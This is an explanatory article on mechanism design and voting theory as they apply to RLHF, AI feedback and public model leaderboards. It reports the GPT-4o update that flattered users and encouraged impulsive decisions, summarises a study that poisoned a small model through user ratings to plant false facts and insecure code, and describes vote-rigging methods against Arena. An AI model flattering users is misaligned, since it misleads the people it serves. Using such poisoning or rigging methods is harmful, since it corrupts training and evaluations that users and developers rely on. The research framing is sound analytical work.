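# Mechanism design for AI systems that aggregate human preferences or negotiate for people

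## How mechanism design describes AI systems that act on reported preferences

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory that studies how to set rules for people who hold information the rule-setter lacks. A town council may not know how much residents would value a bridge, and a seller may not know what a painting is worth to each buyer. The residents and buyers may benefit from misreporting these values. Most of game theory takes the rules as given and predicts how people will play. A mechanism designer starts from the desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested people will produce it. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) therefore describes the field as game theory "run in reverse". The field began with work by the economist Leonid Hurwicz in 1960. He shared the 2007 Nobel memorial prize in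 economics with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, who had developed it further.

Mechanism design is relevant to AI because developers now build systems whose behaviour depends on the preferences people report. Companies train chatbots on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Other systems negotiate or choose on behalf of a single person. Someone who wants such a system to behave in a particular way can have the same reason to misreport as a buyer at an auction. The theorems that economists proved for auctions and elections hold whether a person or a neural network applies the rule.

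### The parts of a mechanism

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) sets out Hurwicz's very general definition of a mechanism, in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. The participants are the people or organisations whose preferences the mechanism should serve. Each has private preferences, which economists also call the participant's type. Each sends a report, such as a number, a ranking, a vote or a yes-or-no answer, which may not match those preferences. An outcome rule turns the reports into a decision. Many mechanisms also include payments to or from the participants.

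In the standard notation, which Nisan uses in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, v_i(a) is the value, in money, that participant i places on outcome a, and p_i is what i pays, so i's utility is v_i(a) − p_i. The outcome and the payments are based on everyone's reports because the rule does not use their true values. An election has no payments, and a ballot that ranks the candidates does not show how much more a voter likes the first than the second. Measuring value in money shows the size of that difference, and the designer can adjust payments when participants would otherwise do better by misreporting their preferences.

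### The second-price auction

Suppose three people want one painting. It is worth €90 to Ada, €70 to Ben and €40 to Cleo. The seller wants to sell it to whoever values it most, but does not know these numbers and has to ask.

Nisan begins with the two most obvious ways to set the price, and both fail. If the seller gives the painting free to the person who reports the highest value, all three will exaggerate and their reports will be useless. If the winner pays her own bid, Ada gains nothing by bidding her true value of €90. If she knew Ben would bid €70, she could bid €71 and gain €19. But she doesn't know his bid, so she has to guess, and she may bid too low and lose the painting to him.

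The economist William Vickrey published a solution in 1961, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the *second*-highest bid. If everyone bids honestly, Ada wins, pays €70 and gains €20. She would still pay €70 if she made any other bid above €70, and she would lose the painting if she bid less than that. Ben could win only by bidding more than €90, and would then pay €90 for something worth €70 to him. The same is true of Cleo, except that she would lose more.

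The same argument holds for any figures. If p is the highest bid among the others, an honest bid wins when the bidder's value is above p and loses when it is below, which is what the bidder would choose if they knew p. A higher bid changes the result only when it wins at a price above the bidder's value, and a lower bid changes it only when it loses an item the bidder could have bought for less than their value. A bid affects whether the bidder wins but not the price they pay if they do, so nobody needs to guess what the others will do.

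The guarantee only covers one person lying alone. If Ben agreed to stay out as a favour, Ada would pay €40 instead of €70. Stanford University's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, lists collusion and fake identities among the weaknesses of the family of mechanisms that includes this auction.

### The revelation principle

A designer could do many things besides collecting sealed bids, such as raising the price in rounds, letting people haggle or holding several votes. Searching through all of these options would be hopeless without the revelation principle. Under this principle, any outcome that a mechanism produces in equilibrium is also the outcome of a *direct* mechanism, in which participants report their preferences and honesty is an equilibrium. A mechanism is in equilibrium when every participant is playing their best strategy given what the others do. The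 philosopher Allan Gibbard formulated a first version of the principle in 1973, and Myerson later gave the most general one.

The proof starts with any mechanism and the equilibrium strategies that specify what each participant would do for each set of preferences they might have. It then constructs a new mechanism that collects people's reported preferences, plays the corresponding equilibrium strategies for them in the original mechanism, and announces the result. Lying to the new mechanism has the same effect as playing the strategy for different preferences in the original one. Participants could not gain by doing that in the original mechanism, because the strategies were in equilibrium, so they cannot gain by lying to the new one. Brown University's *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025), a set of lecture notes, summarizes the idea as "the mechanism lies for them".

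The same notes apply this to an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays twice the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid half one's value, so Ada, Ben and Cleo would bid €45, €35 and €20, and Ada would pay 2 × €35 = €70. A machine that collects true values and halves them before bidding is therefore the same mechanism as the second-price auction.

The principle is most useful for proving that a goal cannot be achieved, because a theorist only has to study truthful direct mechanisms. If none of them achieves the goal, then no mechanism achieves it in equilibrium, however many rounds it has or however complex its messages are.

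Nisan points out that a mechanism with several rounds can demand much less communication than one that asks people for their full preferences, so the revelation principle does not mean designers should always ask for them. Bidders may also find it easier to say whether they would buy at a given price than to name an exact value. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences stresses that honesty may be one equilibrium among several, and that the principle does not ensure people will settle on the good one.

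### Properties a mechanism can have

A mechanism is *strategyproof*, which economists often call "dominant-strategy incentive compatible", if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The second-price auction is an example. Let a and p_i be the outcome and payment when participant i is honest, and a′ and p_i′ those when i lies. The mechanism is strategyproof if v_i(a) − p_i ≥ v_i(a′) − p_i′ for every participant, every lie and every set of reports from the others.

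A mechanism is *Bayesian incentive compatible* if reporting honestly is best for each participant on average, given their beliefs about the others and assuming the others are honest. This guarantee can fail if those beliefs are wrong or others lie, whereas strategyproofness requires no assumptions about other participants.

An auction can make honesty the best policy on average but not in every case. Suppose that the highest of three reports wins and the winner pays two-thirds of that report, and that each bidder believes the other two values are equally likely to fall anywhere between €0 and €100. A bidder with value v who reports r beats two honest rivals with probability (r/100)² and gains v − 2r/3 on winning. The expected gain is the product of the two, which is largest at r = v, so honesty is best on average. If Ada values the item at €90 and wins with an honest report, she pays €60.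 But if she learned that the highest rival report was Ben's €70, she would report €71 and pay about €47. An AI agent that could predict rivals' reports well could often gain by misreporting in this way. Ghoroghi notes more generally that a mechanism can be incentive compatible under one set of beliefs but not under another.

The other properties concern what participants and outsiders get. A mechanism is *individually rational* if taking part leaves no participant worse off. Some authors require this in every case, others only on average once a participant knows their own preferences. A mechanism is *budget balanced* if the payments sum to zero, so no outsider needs to subsidise it. Teaching slides from the University of Lübeck add a weak version that allows a surplus but not a deficit. A mechanism is *efficient* if it always picks the outcome with the highest social welfare, which is the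 sum of the participants' values.

These requirements can conflict. Say a bridge costs €100 and is worth €50, €40 and €30 to three residents. The total is €120, so an efficient mechanism builds it. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which generalises the second-price auction, charges each resident the cost minus what the others say the bridge is worth to them. The charges are €30, €20 and €10. Nobody can lower their own charge by lying while the bridge still goes ahead, and each resident ends up €20 better off. But the charges raise only €60, so someone outside the group has to pay the remaining €40. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that a designer can balance the budget by accepting a weaker requirement, Bayesian incentive compatibility. However, some people would rather not take part in their mechanism once they know their own preferences, so it works only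 where participation is compulsory.

### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

The best-known use of reported preferences in AI is a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it because people can recognise a good answer far more easily than they can write down what makes one good. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe the standard version in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

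It starts with comparisons. A rater, a person whose judgments the developer uses in training, sees a prompt and two candidate answers and picks the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, a function r that gives every answer a single score, so that the scores predict the raters' choices as well as possible. The usual assumption about how scores relate to choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

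P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

Only the gap between the two scores matters. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

In the last step the developer trains the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model as it was before, the base model. The result is a policy: a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. If training reaches its ideal optimum, the policy is

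policy(y) proportional to base(y) · exp(β r(y))

The number β sets how hard training tilts the model towards high scores. (Other texts, Stanford's among them, use β differently in their formulas, with a larger β meaning a stronger pull back to the base model.)

The pipeline can turn a modest majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer a cautious answer to a blunt one, and that the base model gives both equally often. The Bradley–Terry fit scores the cautious answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The trained model then gives the cautious answer 60% of the time with β = 1, 88% with β = 5, and 98% with β = 10.

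The fit would have been identical if all the raters had agreed that caution was better but had clicked the wrong button 40% of the time. The usual statistical reading of RLHF is close to this, since it treats conflicting labels as noise around a shared judgment. Halpern and colleagues argue that when raters really do disagree, fitting a single reward to their labels aggregates their preferences and makes a hidden trade-off between people's values. The editors of SIGecom Exchanges (2026), a newsletter on economics and computation, call this "voting in disguise".

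So RLHF has most of the parts of a mechanism. The raters are participants, their comparisons are reports, and the fitting and training together form the outcome rule. It lacks the kind of payments that keep Ada honest, because raters may earn a wage but nobody charges them for changing the result. This doesn't show that raters misreport, but Stanford University lists strategic annotation among the reasons why labels may not reveal what people want. RLHF also differs from an ordinary election in two ways. It has to generalize from a few comparisons by a few people to answers, prompts and users that the data never covered. And its outcome is a policy, so a reward model can have an attractive property that the trained model lacks.

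### Combining many people's preferences, or acting for one person

In RLHF, the AI developer's system is the mechanism, or a large part of it, because it turns many people's reports into one outcome for all of them. A tool that reads a town's comments and drafts a common statement does the same. The designer of such a system chooses the rule and has to consider what people will report under it.

An AI agent that acts for one person, its principal, reports, bargains or chooses on that person's behalf, usually inside a mechanism that someone else designed. Ghoroghi's examples come from buildings, where software increasingly acts for occupants, owners and operators whose interests conflict. In a negotiation over a retrofit, each side has private information and a reason to misreport it. Misreporting raises a different concern here, because the principal may *want* the agent to do it. Suppose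 Ada enters an auction where winners pay their own bids, and gives her true value to an agent that works out the best lower bid. The agent does for her what the machine in the revelation principle does for everyone. She has no reason to lie to the agent, as long as it is competent and loyal, but the bids the seller receives are no more truthful than before.

Different theorems set the limits for these two jobs. Voting theorems, mainly Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, apply to systems that combine many people's preferences, which usually can't use payments to encourage honest reports. Agents that bargain over a price are limited by the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem on trade between a buyer and a seller, which Ghoroghi applies to the retrofit case. Stable matching theory covers agents that submit rankings for a school place or a job. It studies assignments in which no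 two parties would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. Some systems do both jobs at once. If every member of a group has an AI agent that votes for them, the voting theorems apply to the rule that counts the votes, and each member still has to ask whether their agent cast the right vote.

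## Deciding whether participants have the motive and the power to misreport

RLHF and most votes don't use payments to encourage honest reports. Whether that is a problem depends on the people who report. Someone who compares chatbot answers for an hourly wage may have no reason to misreport. Protections against misreporting usually add expense or reduce accuracy, so a designer first needs to know whether anyone would misreport without them.

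### Three questions to ask of any system

A participant has little reason to misreport unless they care which outcome the mechanism picks, their report can change that outcome, and they know enough about the rule and the other reports to tell which misreport would help. Ada meets all three conditions if winners pay their own bids. She wants the painting, her bid can win it, and she can judge from even a rough idea of Ben's bid how far below €90 to bid.

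A participant's power to change the result usually shrinks as the number of participants grows. Suppose 1,000 other people vote between two answers, and each is equally likely to choose either. One more vote decides the result only if the others tie, which happens about 2.5% of the time. If each of them has a 55% chance of choosing the first answer, they tie in about one of every 6,000 elections.

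A reward model differs from this election because every label moves a score a little, and because the labels cover a huge range of topics. A rater who provides the only labels on an obscure question has a lot of power over how the model answers it. A rater's power depends on how many other reports bear on the same question, and the total number of reports can be a poor guide to that.

People also send wrong reports for different reasons. A *strategic* participant misreports to get an outcome they prefer. A *malicious* one wants to do damage or serve an outside interest, for example by spreading false financial news through a chatbot. A *careless* one clicks without reading. Carelessness requires no motive, power or knowledge, so a designer can't use the three questions to rule it out.

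The same number of bad labels can have very different effects. Suppose 1,000 raters compare a cautious answer with a blunt one, and 550 honestly prefer the cautious one. If a typical group of 100 raters starts clicking at random, the cautious answer still wins by about 545 to 455. If those 100 all choose the blunt answer on purpose, the blunt answer wins by 505 to 495. Random clicks do less damage because they partly cancel out. Careless raters can still do harm if they share a habit, such as always picking the longer answer.

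### Paid raters

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers have recruited raters through crowd-work sites such as Mechanical Turk and contractors such as Scale AI. Developers ask these raters to pick the output that best meets a stated criterion, such as being helpful or unbiased.

Like an exam marker, a rater in this position is supposed to apply the company's guidelines rather than express her own preferences. She probably has no more at stake in the finished model than anyone else, and she usually can't see what other raters chose or how her labels change the reward model. So the usual worry that voters will misstate their preferences to get their way hardly applies to her.

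She does have a reason to save effort, because reading two long answers carefully takes minutes and clicking takes a second. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, therefore treat effort and truthfulness as separate parts of a rater's strategy. A rater can work hard and then lie, or be willing to tell the truth but not make the effort to find it. They propose a mechanism to deal with both problems, but the paper does not yet prove that it works.

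Contested topics are the main exception. A rater with strong views on abortion may care how a chatbot discusses it, and she can choose her own side's answer every time without knowing how the chatbot is trained. This is honest if the developer asked which answer she prefers, but it is misreporting if the developer asked which answer is more balanced.

### Users who click thumbs up or down

Unlike paid raters, users have to use the model themselves. Most seem to use the feedback buttons for ordinary complaints and praise, and someone who clicks thumbs-down because the code didn't run is reporting honestly. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, of whom 84.2% said they had given feedback through the interface and 76.0% said they had used the thumbs buttons. Their feedback was mainly about how well ChatGPT performed, although OpenAI had originally asked for reports of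 risks and harms too.

Users' clicks can cause harm even when users click honestly, as OpenAI found in April 2025. On April 25, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began withdrawing the update the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of the cause. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such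 feedback can favour agreeable answers.

The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of evidence. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

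OpenAI does not mention any deliberate manipulation. As far as anyone knows, users honestly reported what they liked at that moment, but this was a bad guide to what was good for them. So rules that reward honesty would not have prevented the problem, which came from what OpenAI measured and how heavily it weighted the result.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes similar problems with a commercial chatbot whose developers trained models to predict when users would click thumbs-up. The predictions agreed well with the team's ordinary reward model but were unsafe to train on directly. Users often saved their thumbs-up for the final answer rather than giving it to a useful clarifying question, so the predictor favoured long-winded replies. They also tended to click at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them and wishing them good night, which taught the predictor to reward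 flattery. After an unsuccessful experiment, the team kept the predictions only as one extra score for ranking candidate answers, which also leaves users with less power over the model, whatever their motives.

Malicious users are a separate concern, and the evidence about them comes from the laboratory. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether someone with only an ordinary account could plant false information in a model. The simulated attacker could write prompts and rate the model's answers, but couldn't edit those answers or access the training system. The main experiments used a small open 7-billion-parameter model and 2,000 pieces of feedback, 200 of them from the attacker.

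In a multiple-choice test about an animal that does not exist, the model chose the false description in 5% of trials before the attack and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. The rate for a fake financial story rose from 34% to about 81%. In open-ended programming tasks, the attacked model wrote code with a particular security flaw 60% of the time. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only overall ability would probably not have noticed the attack.

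Adding honest feedback gave surprisingly little protection. When the researchers mixed 100 malicious ratings into 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the fake financial story 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's ratings all push the model in the same direction, while the ordinary ones concern other matters and so don't counteract them. This is the obscure-question problem again, since the attacker has few or no opponents on the topic she picks.

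These numbers are not a reliable forecast. When the researchers asked an open question about what the animal was, instead of offering two choices, the model's answers reverted to its earlier knowledge, even with 2,000 malicious ratings out of 5,000. With 5,000 out of 10,000, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. A different training method, direct preference optimization, produced an effect of 11% in the multiple-choice test. This looks much weaker than the main result, although Hillel and colleagues call the two comparable. They also could not test the filters that commercial developers use, and an attacker would have less influence if a developer gave thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only a minor role in scoring.

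### Voters on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards rank AI models by popular vote. On the best known, Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, after which the site reveals the models' names. The site fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes, as a developer does to train a reward model, but it scores each AI model rather than each answer.

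A high rank is good publicity for a developer, and the ranking has become a business in itself. Arena raised money in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

Gamblers also have a stake in Arena's rankings. A bet on the prediction market Polymarket about which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026 depends on who leads Arena's text leaderboard at noon, New York time, on December 31. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* points out that someone with no connection to an AI company could profit from shifting the ranking. (Castle sells software for detecting bots, so it has an interest in warning about them.) PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football* reports that the rival exchange Kalshi also settles bets on Arena's rankings.

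The sums bet on which company will have the top AI model are moderate. Struct's *Will Google have the top AI model on August 31* lists about $2 million in trades by 3,554 traders on one bet in 2025, and DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* gives about $1.95 million across two exchanges for November 2026. Any one person could expect to win much less than the total traded, so these figures are a loose upper limit on what a gambler would spend on rigging the outcome.

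Arena's top rankings are easier to manipulate than the size of the site suggests, because the top models have similar scores. A model that leads another by 17 points should win only about 52% of the votes between them. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated dishonest voting on an offline copy of the leaderboard. Moving the second-placed model to first took 696 dishonest votes, and moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. But the attacker had to submit about 45,000 prompts in the first case and 206,000 in the second, because the target model came up only occasionally.

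Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that attackers can improve a target model's rank even with votes between two other models. The site calculates all the scores together, so such a vote can, for instance, lower the score of the rival just above the target. In simulations using about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models, 20,000 rigged votes under ideal conditions raised the target about four places on average when the attacker acted only if the target appeared, and about ten when the attacker used every vote. In a more realistic test with 25 models, the average gain was three to five places. Some models in the simulations rose after only hundreds of rigged votes.

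All of this depends on the voter working out which model wrote which answer. The site hides the names to prevent this, but models have recognisable habits of style, and the researchers who ran the first simulation could identify a chosen model more than 95% of the time for most of the 22 they tested.

The first simulation assumed weak defences, and its designers worked with Arena to strengthen the real ones. The site already limited how fast people could vote and looked for bots and suspicious users, and it was adding logins and further checks. Min and colleagues tried several defences, with mixed results. When they discarded votes in which a model lost despite a predicted chance of winning above 70%, their better rigging strategies still gained six or seven places. In early 2025 Arena knew of no attempt to rig its rankings, and Castle concedes that nobody outside Arena knows what an attack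 would cost today. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found that rankings based on past Arena data remained vulnerable to strategic voting and to strategic choices of prompts and of which models to enter. Its main results assume that voters can identify the models, and it leaves tests on live rankings to future work.

### Developers who choose what appears on a leaderboard

The best evidence of strategic behaviour on the real site concerns the companies that enter models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied data on 2 million Arena votes and 243 models. They found that Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to releasing Llama 4. A developer who does this is choosing which of several measurements the public sees, rather than misreporting a preference.

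Luck alone can then raise a score. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model on the live site, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about plus or minus 20 points. If that is a 95% interval, the better of two identical copies would score about 6 points above its true score on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points above. Real versions differ, so the developer has more to choose from. When the team entered two different versions of a larger model, their scores were 38 points apart, with nine models in between.

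Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard and began the study after a disappointing experience with it. Their criticism of Arena's policies should therefore be read with some care, though anyone could repeat the test with identical models. The companies that tested models privately broke no rule, since Arena allowed it. Arena is still the clearest case of participants who want a high rank, can affect it and see enough of the results to know how.

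### Paying clients and consulted citizens

A business that pays for its own model cares a great deal about the result and has almost complete control over it. But it has no reason to lie, because false feedback would only get it a worse model. The incentive changes when several clients share a model.

Suppose three hospitals share a system that drafts letters to patients, and the developer sets its caution, on a scale from 0 to 10, to the average of what they request. They want 6, 4 and 2, so honest requests give 4. The first hospital can ask for 10 and pull the average up to 5.3, closer to what it wants. The hospital that wants 2 then asks for 0, and the one that wants 4 asks for 2. The average is 4 again, but the developer now thinks its clients disagree far more than they do. The hospitals didn't need inside knowledge to do this, because they only had to exaggerate in the right direction.

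Citizens who help choose a model's principles could behave in the same way. People with strong religious or political convictions may care a lot about what a chatbot tells millions of others. Their power depends on who takes part and whether the company has to follow the result. An open online consultation is vulnerable to organised campaigns. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing the methods used to select representative citizens' assemblies, which would make it harder for a campaign to pack the group with its supporters. But each member of a small assembly has more influence, and so more reason to exaggerate.

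### The case against worrying about misreports

A sceptic could still think that the theory of strategic voting has little to do with how companies train AI. Most paid raters have no stake in the result and follow instructions. Much of the rest of training no longer depends on human comparisons, so raters have no chance to distort it. A program can check whether code passes its tests or whether a sum is right. In constitutional AI, people write a list of principles, and a language model uses them to judge which of two answers is better. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training.

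Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, arguing that preferences are the wrong target because they leave out much of what people value. They think an AI system should instead meet standards that suit its role in society, such as assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. Similarly, a good doctor won't prescribe antibiotics for a cold even if the patient wants them. The GPT-4o episode fits this view well, since users got the kind of responses they had clicked to approve.

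The sceptic is right about much of training. Whether a program runs doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and even an honest survey of what users enjoy would not tell a developer how an assistant ought to behave. But many questions have no automatic test. Whether an answer about immigration is balanced depends on a standard, and people disagree about standards as much as they do about answers. Conitzer and colleagues point out that even with a constitution, someone must decide who has a say in it and how to combine their preferences. The researchers who introduced constitutional AI admitted that they chose their principles "in a fairly ad-hoc way".

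Written principles therefore move the disagreement to the people who write them or advise on them. They may also give these people more reason to misreport, because one sentence in a constitution can affect every conversation on a subject, while a single comparison usually affects a narrow set of answers. An interest group would gain little by having its members work as raters, but it could gain a lot by getting that sentence changed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal has the same problem, because people who negotiate a standard have preferences about it and can misstate them.

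### Where misreporting is a real threat today

Public leaderboards are the only setting here where all three answers are clearly yes. The evidence about developers comes from the live site, while the evidence about dishonest voters comes from several simulations, which all found a danger but can't be used to judge how well today's defences work. Feedback buttons belong on the list only where a developer trains heavily on what users click, and in that case malicious users are a more likely problem than strategic ones.

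| Participants | Do they care? | Can they change the result? | Do they know enough? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers on leaderboards | Yes | Yes, by choosing which version to publish | Yes, they see the scores | Strong: audit and test on the live site |
| Voters on leaderboards | A few do, such as gamblers | Yes, with hundreds or thousands of votes | Yes, if they can recognise models | Moderate: offline simulations |
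| Users who click thumbs | Most want better answers; a few may be malicious | Yes, if training relies on clicks | Yes, in the laboratory | Moderate for power, on small models; weak for motive |
| Clients who share a model | Yes | Yes, if there are few of them | Often, since exaggeration is enough | Weak: reasoning about incentives |
| Consulted citizens | Some do, strongly | Depends on numbers and on the company | Often, since exaggeration is enough | Weak: reasoning about incentives |
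| Paid raters | Rarely, except on contested topics | A little each | Rarely | Weak: inferred from how they work |

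## Choosing a voting rule when no rule has every desired property

A designer who combines several people's rankings has to choose a rule for doing it, and the choice can decide the result even if everyone is honest. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
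| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda rule gives an option two points for each voter who ranks it first and one for each who ranks it second. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. An instant runoff removes C, which has the fewest first-place votes, and passes its six ballots to those voters' next choices. A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs uses head-to-head votes. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majorities form a cycle. Ranked pairs ignores the narrowest victory, A's win over B, so B comes first.

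So the same ballots can elect any of the three, depending on the voting rule. The economist Kenneth Arrow listed the properties a good rule should have and proved that no rule has them all.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow studied rules that turn individual rankings into a single ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in the form that is now standard:

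- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule accepts any combination of individual rankings.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- *Unanimity* (or weak Pareto): if everyone ranks A above B, so does the group.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no one person whose preferences the group's ranking always follows.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B, and not on where they put C.

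No rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. When there are only two, majority voting does.

With three options, majority voting on each pair can produce a cycle. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo rank three answers as follows: Ada A > B > C, Ben B > C > A, and Cleo C > A > B. A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one. There is no Condorcet winner, meaning an answer that beats each of the others, so a developer who wants to train a model towards the group's favourite answer can't identify one this way.

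A proof in *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) shows why no rule can meet all five conditions, by identifying a dictator in any rule that meets the four conditions other than non-dictatorship.

If every voter ranks B either first or last, the group must also rank B first or last. Suppose instead that the group put A at or above B, and B at or above C. Every voter could move C above A without changing how they compare B with anything. By independence, the group would still have A at or above B and B at or above C, and therefore A at or above C. But everyone now prefers C to A, so unanimity requires the group to rank C above A.

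Next, suppose everyone ranks B last, so the group does too, and voters then move B to the top of their ballots one at a time. At each step the group must rank B either first or last, so B jumps from last to first when one voter, Dora, changes her ballot. Now suppose Dora ranks A above B and B above C, while the others leave B where it was at the jump and order A and C however they like. Everyone compares A with B as they did just before the jump, when the group put A above B. Everyone compares B with C as they did just after it, when the group put B above C. The group therefore puts A above C because Dora does, even if all the others disagree.

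The same argument with C as the moving option shows that somebody dictates the order of A and B. That person must be Dora, because her change alone reversed the group's order of those two.

Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual conclusion that designers should relax independence, because the alternatives are rules that give power to a dictator, a small ruling group or individuals with vetoes. Relaxing independence may not be much of a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an objection by Gerry Mackie about the 2000 US presidential election. Independence prevents a rule from using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader when it ranks Al Gore against George W. Bush, even though Nader was on the ballot and was not irrelevant. A voter who ranks Nader between the other two may well see a bigger difference between them than one who ranks him last.

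The Borda rule uses this kind of information. According to Stanford University, it still satisfies a weaker form of independence, which also lets the choice between A and B depend on how many options each voter ranks between them.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Arrow's theorem applies even if all the rankings are honest. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a similar result about misreporting. If a rule picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance, and at least three options can win, the rule is strategyproof only if one voter is a dictator whose favourite always wins.

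The majority circle shows that voters can sometimes gain by lying under any rule that picks the Condorcet winner when there is one. Ada, Ben and Cleo's rankings have no Condorcet winner, and each answer is somebody's last choice. If the rule picks A, Ben can gain by falsely ranking C first. C then beats both other answers by two votes to one, so the rule must pick C, and Ben gets his second choice instead of his last. If the rule picks B, Cleo can do the same by ranking A first, and if it picks C, Ada can do it by ranking B first.

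Reny (2001), in *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, proves the two theorems side by side, almost line by line. If A wins under a strategyproof rule and one voter then changes her ballot without lowering A relative to any other option, A must still win. Suppose B won instead. If her old ranking had B above A, she would have gained by submitting the new one. If it had A above B, then so does the new ranking, and a voter who sincerely held the new ranking would gain by submitting the old one.

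It follows that an option wins whenever everybody ranks it first, because some set of ballots makes it win, and raising it to the top of each ballot can't stop it from winning. Reny then puts A first and B last on every ballot and raises B one voter at a time, until a single voter's change makes B the winner. A few more steps show that this voter is a dictator for A, meaning that A wins whenever this voter ranks it first, whatever the others do. Every other option has a dictator too, and it has to be the same person, since two dictators could rank different options first and both options would have to win.

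Nipkow (2026), in *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite*, gives computer-checked proofs of both theorems.

Replacing rankings with another kind of ballot does not prevent manipulation. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, covered every procedure that does not involve chance, including those in which people award stars or vote in several rounds. If at least three outcomes are possible and there is no dictator, some participant could have preferences for which no strategy is best regardless of what the others do. But none of these proofs shows that profitable lies are common, or that people would notice when they could benefit from lying.

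### An election with ten raters

The Borda rule is especially relevant because ordinary RLHF behaves much like it, as Halpern and colleagues explain. Suppose ten raters rank answers A, B and C. Five report A > B > C, four report B > A > C, and one reports C > A > B. Each ranking gives two points to the first answer, one to the second and none to the third. A gets 15 points, B gets 13 and C gets 2, so A wins.

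The four raters who prefer B can make it win by pretending that A is the worst answer. If they report B > C > A, A falls to 11 points, C rises to 6, and B wins with an unchanged 13. A would still beat B by six votes to four in a head-to-head vote, because no rater has changed their order of those two answers. Arrow's theorem shows that such violations of independence are hard to avoid, and this one rewards raters for misreporting their preferences.

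Any three of the four voters could have done this, but two would only have produced a tie, and one would not have changed the result. In other elections a single voter is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with four options and three voters, where one voter reports A > B > C > D and the other two report B > A > C > D. If the options get four, three, two and one points in order of rank, B beats A by 11 to 10. If the first voter instead reports A > C > D > B, B drops to 9 and A wins.

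The five raters who prefer A might anticipate this tactic and bury B in the same way, by reporting A > C > B. A and C then tie on 11 points. The tenth rater can break the tie by moving A to the bottom of her ballot. C then wins with 11 points to A's 10 and B's 9, even though nine of the ten raters think it is the worst answer.

When critics objected that voters could manipulate his rule by misreporting their preferences, Borda is said to have replied that he meant it for honest people. Ramon Lull and Nicholas of Cusa, who had recommended the same method centuries earlier, wanted voters to swear before voting that they would tell the truth.

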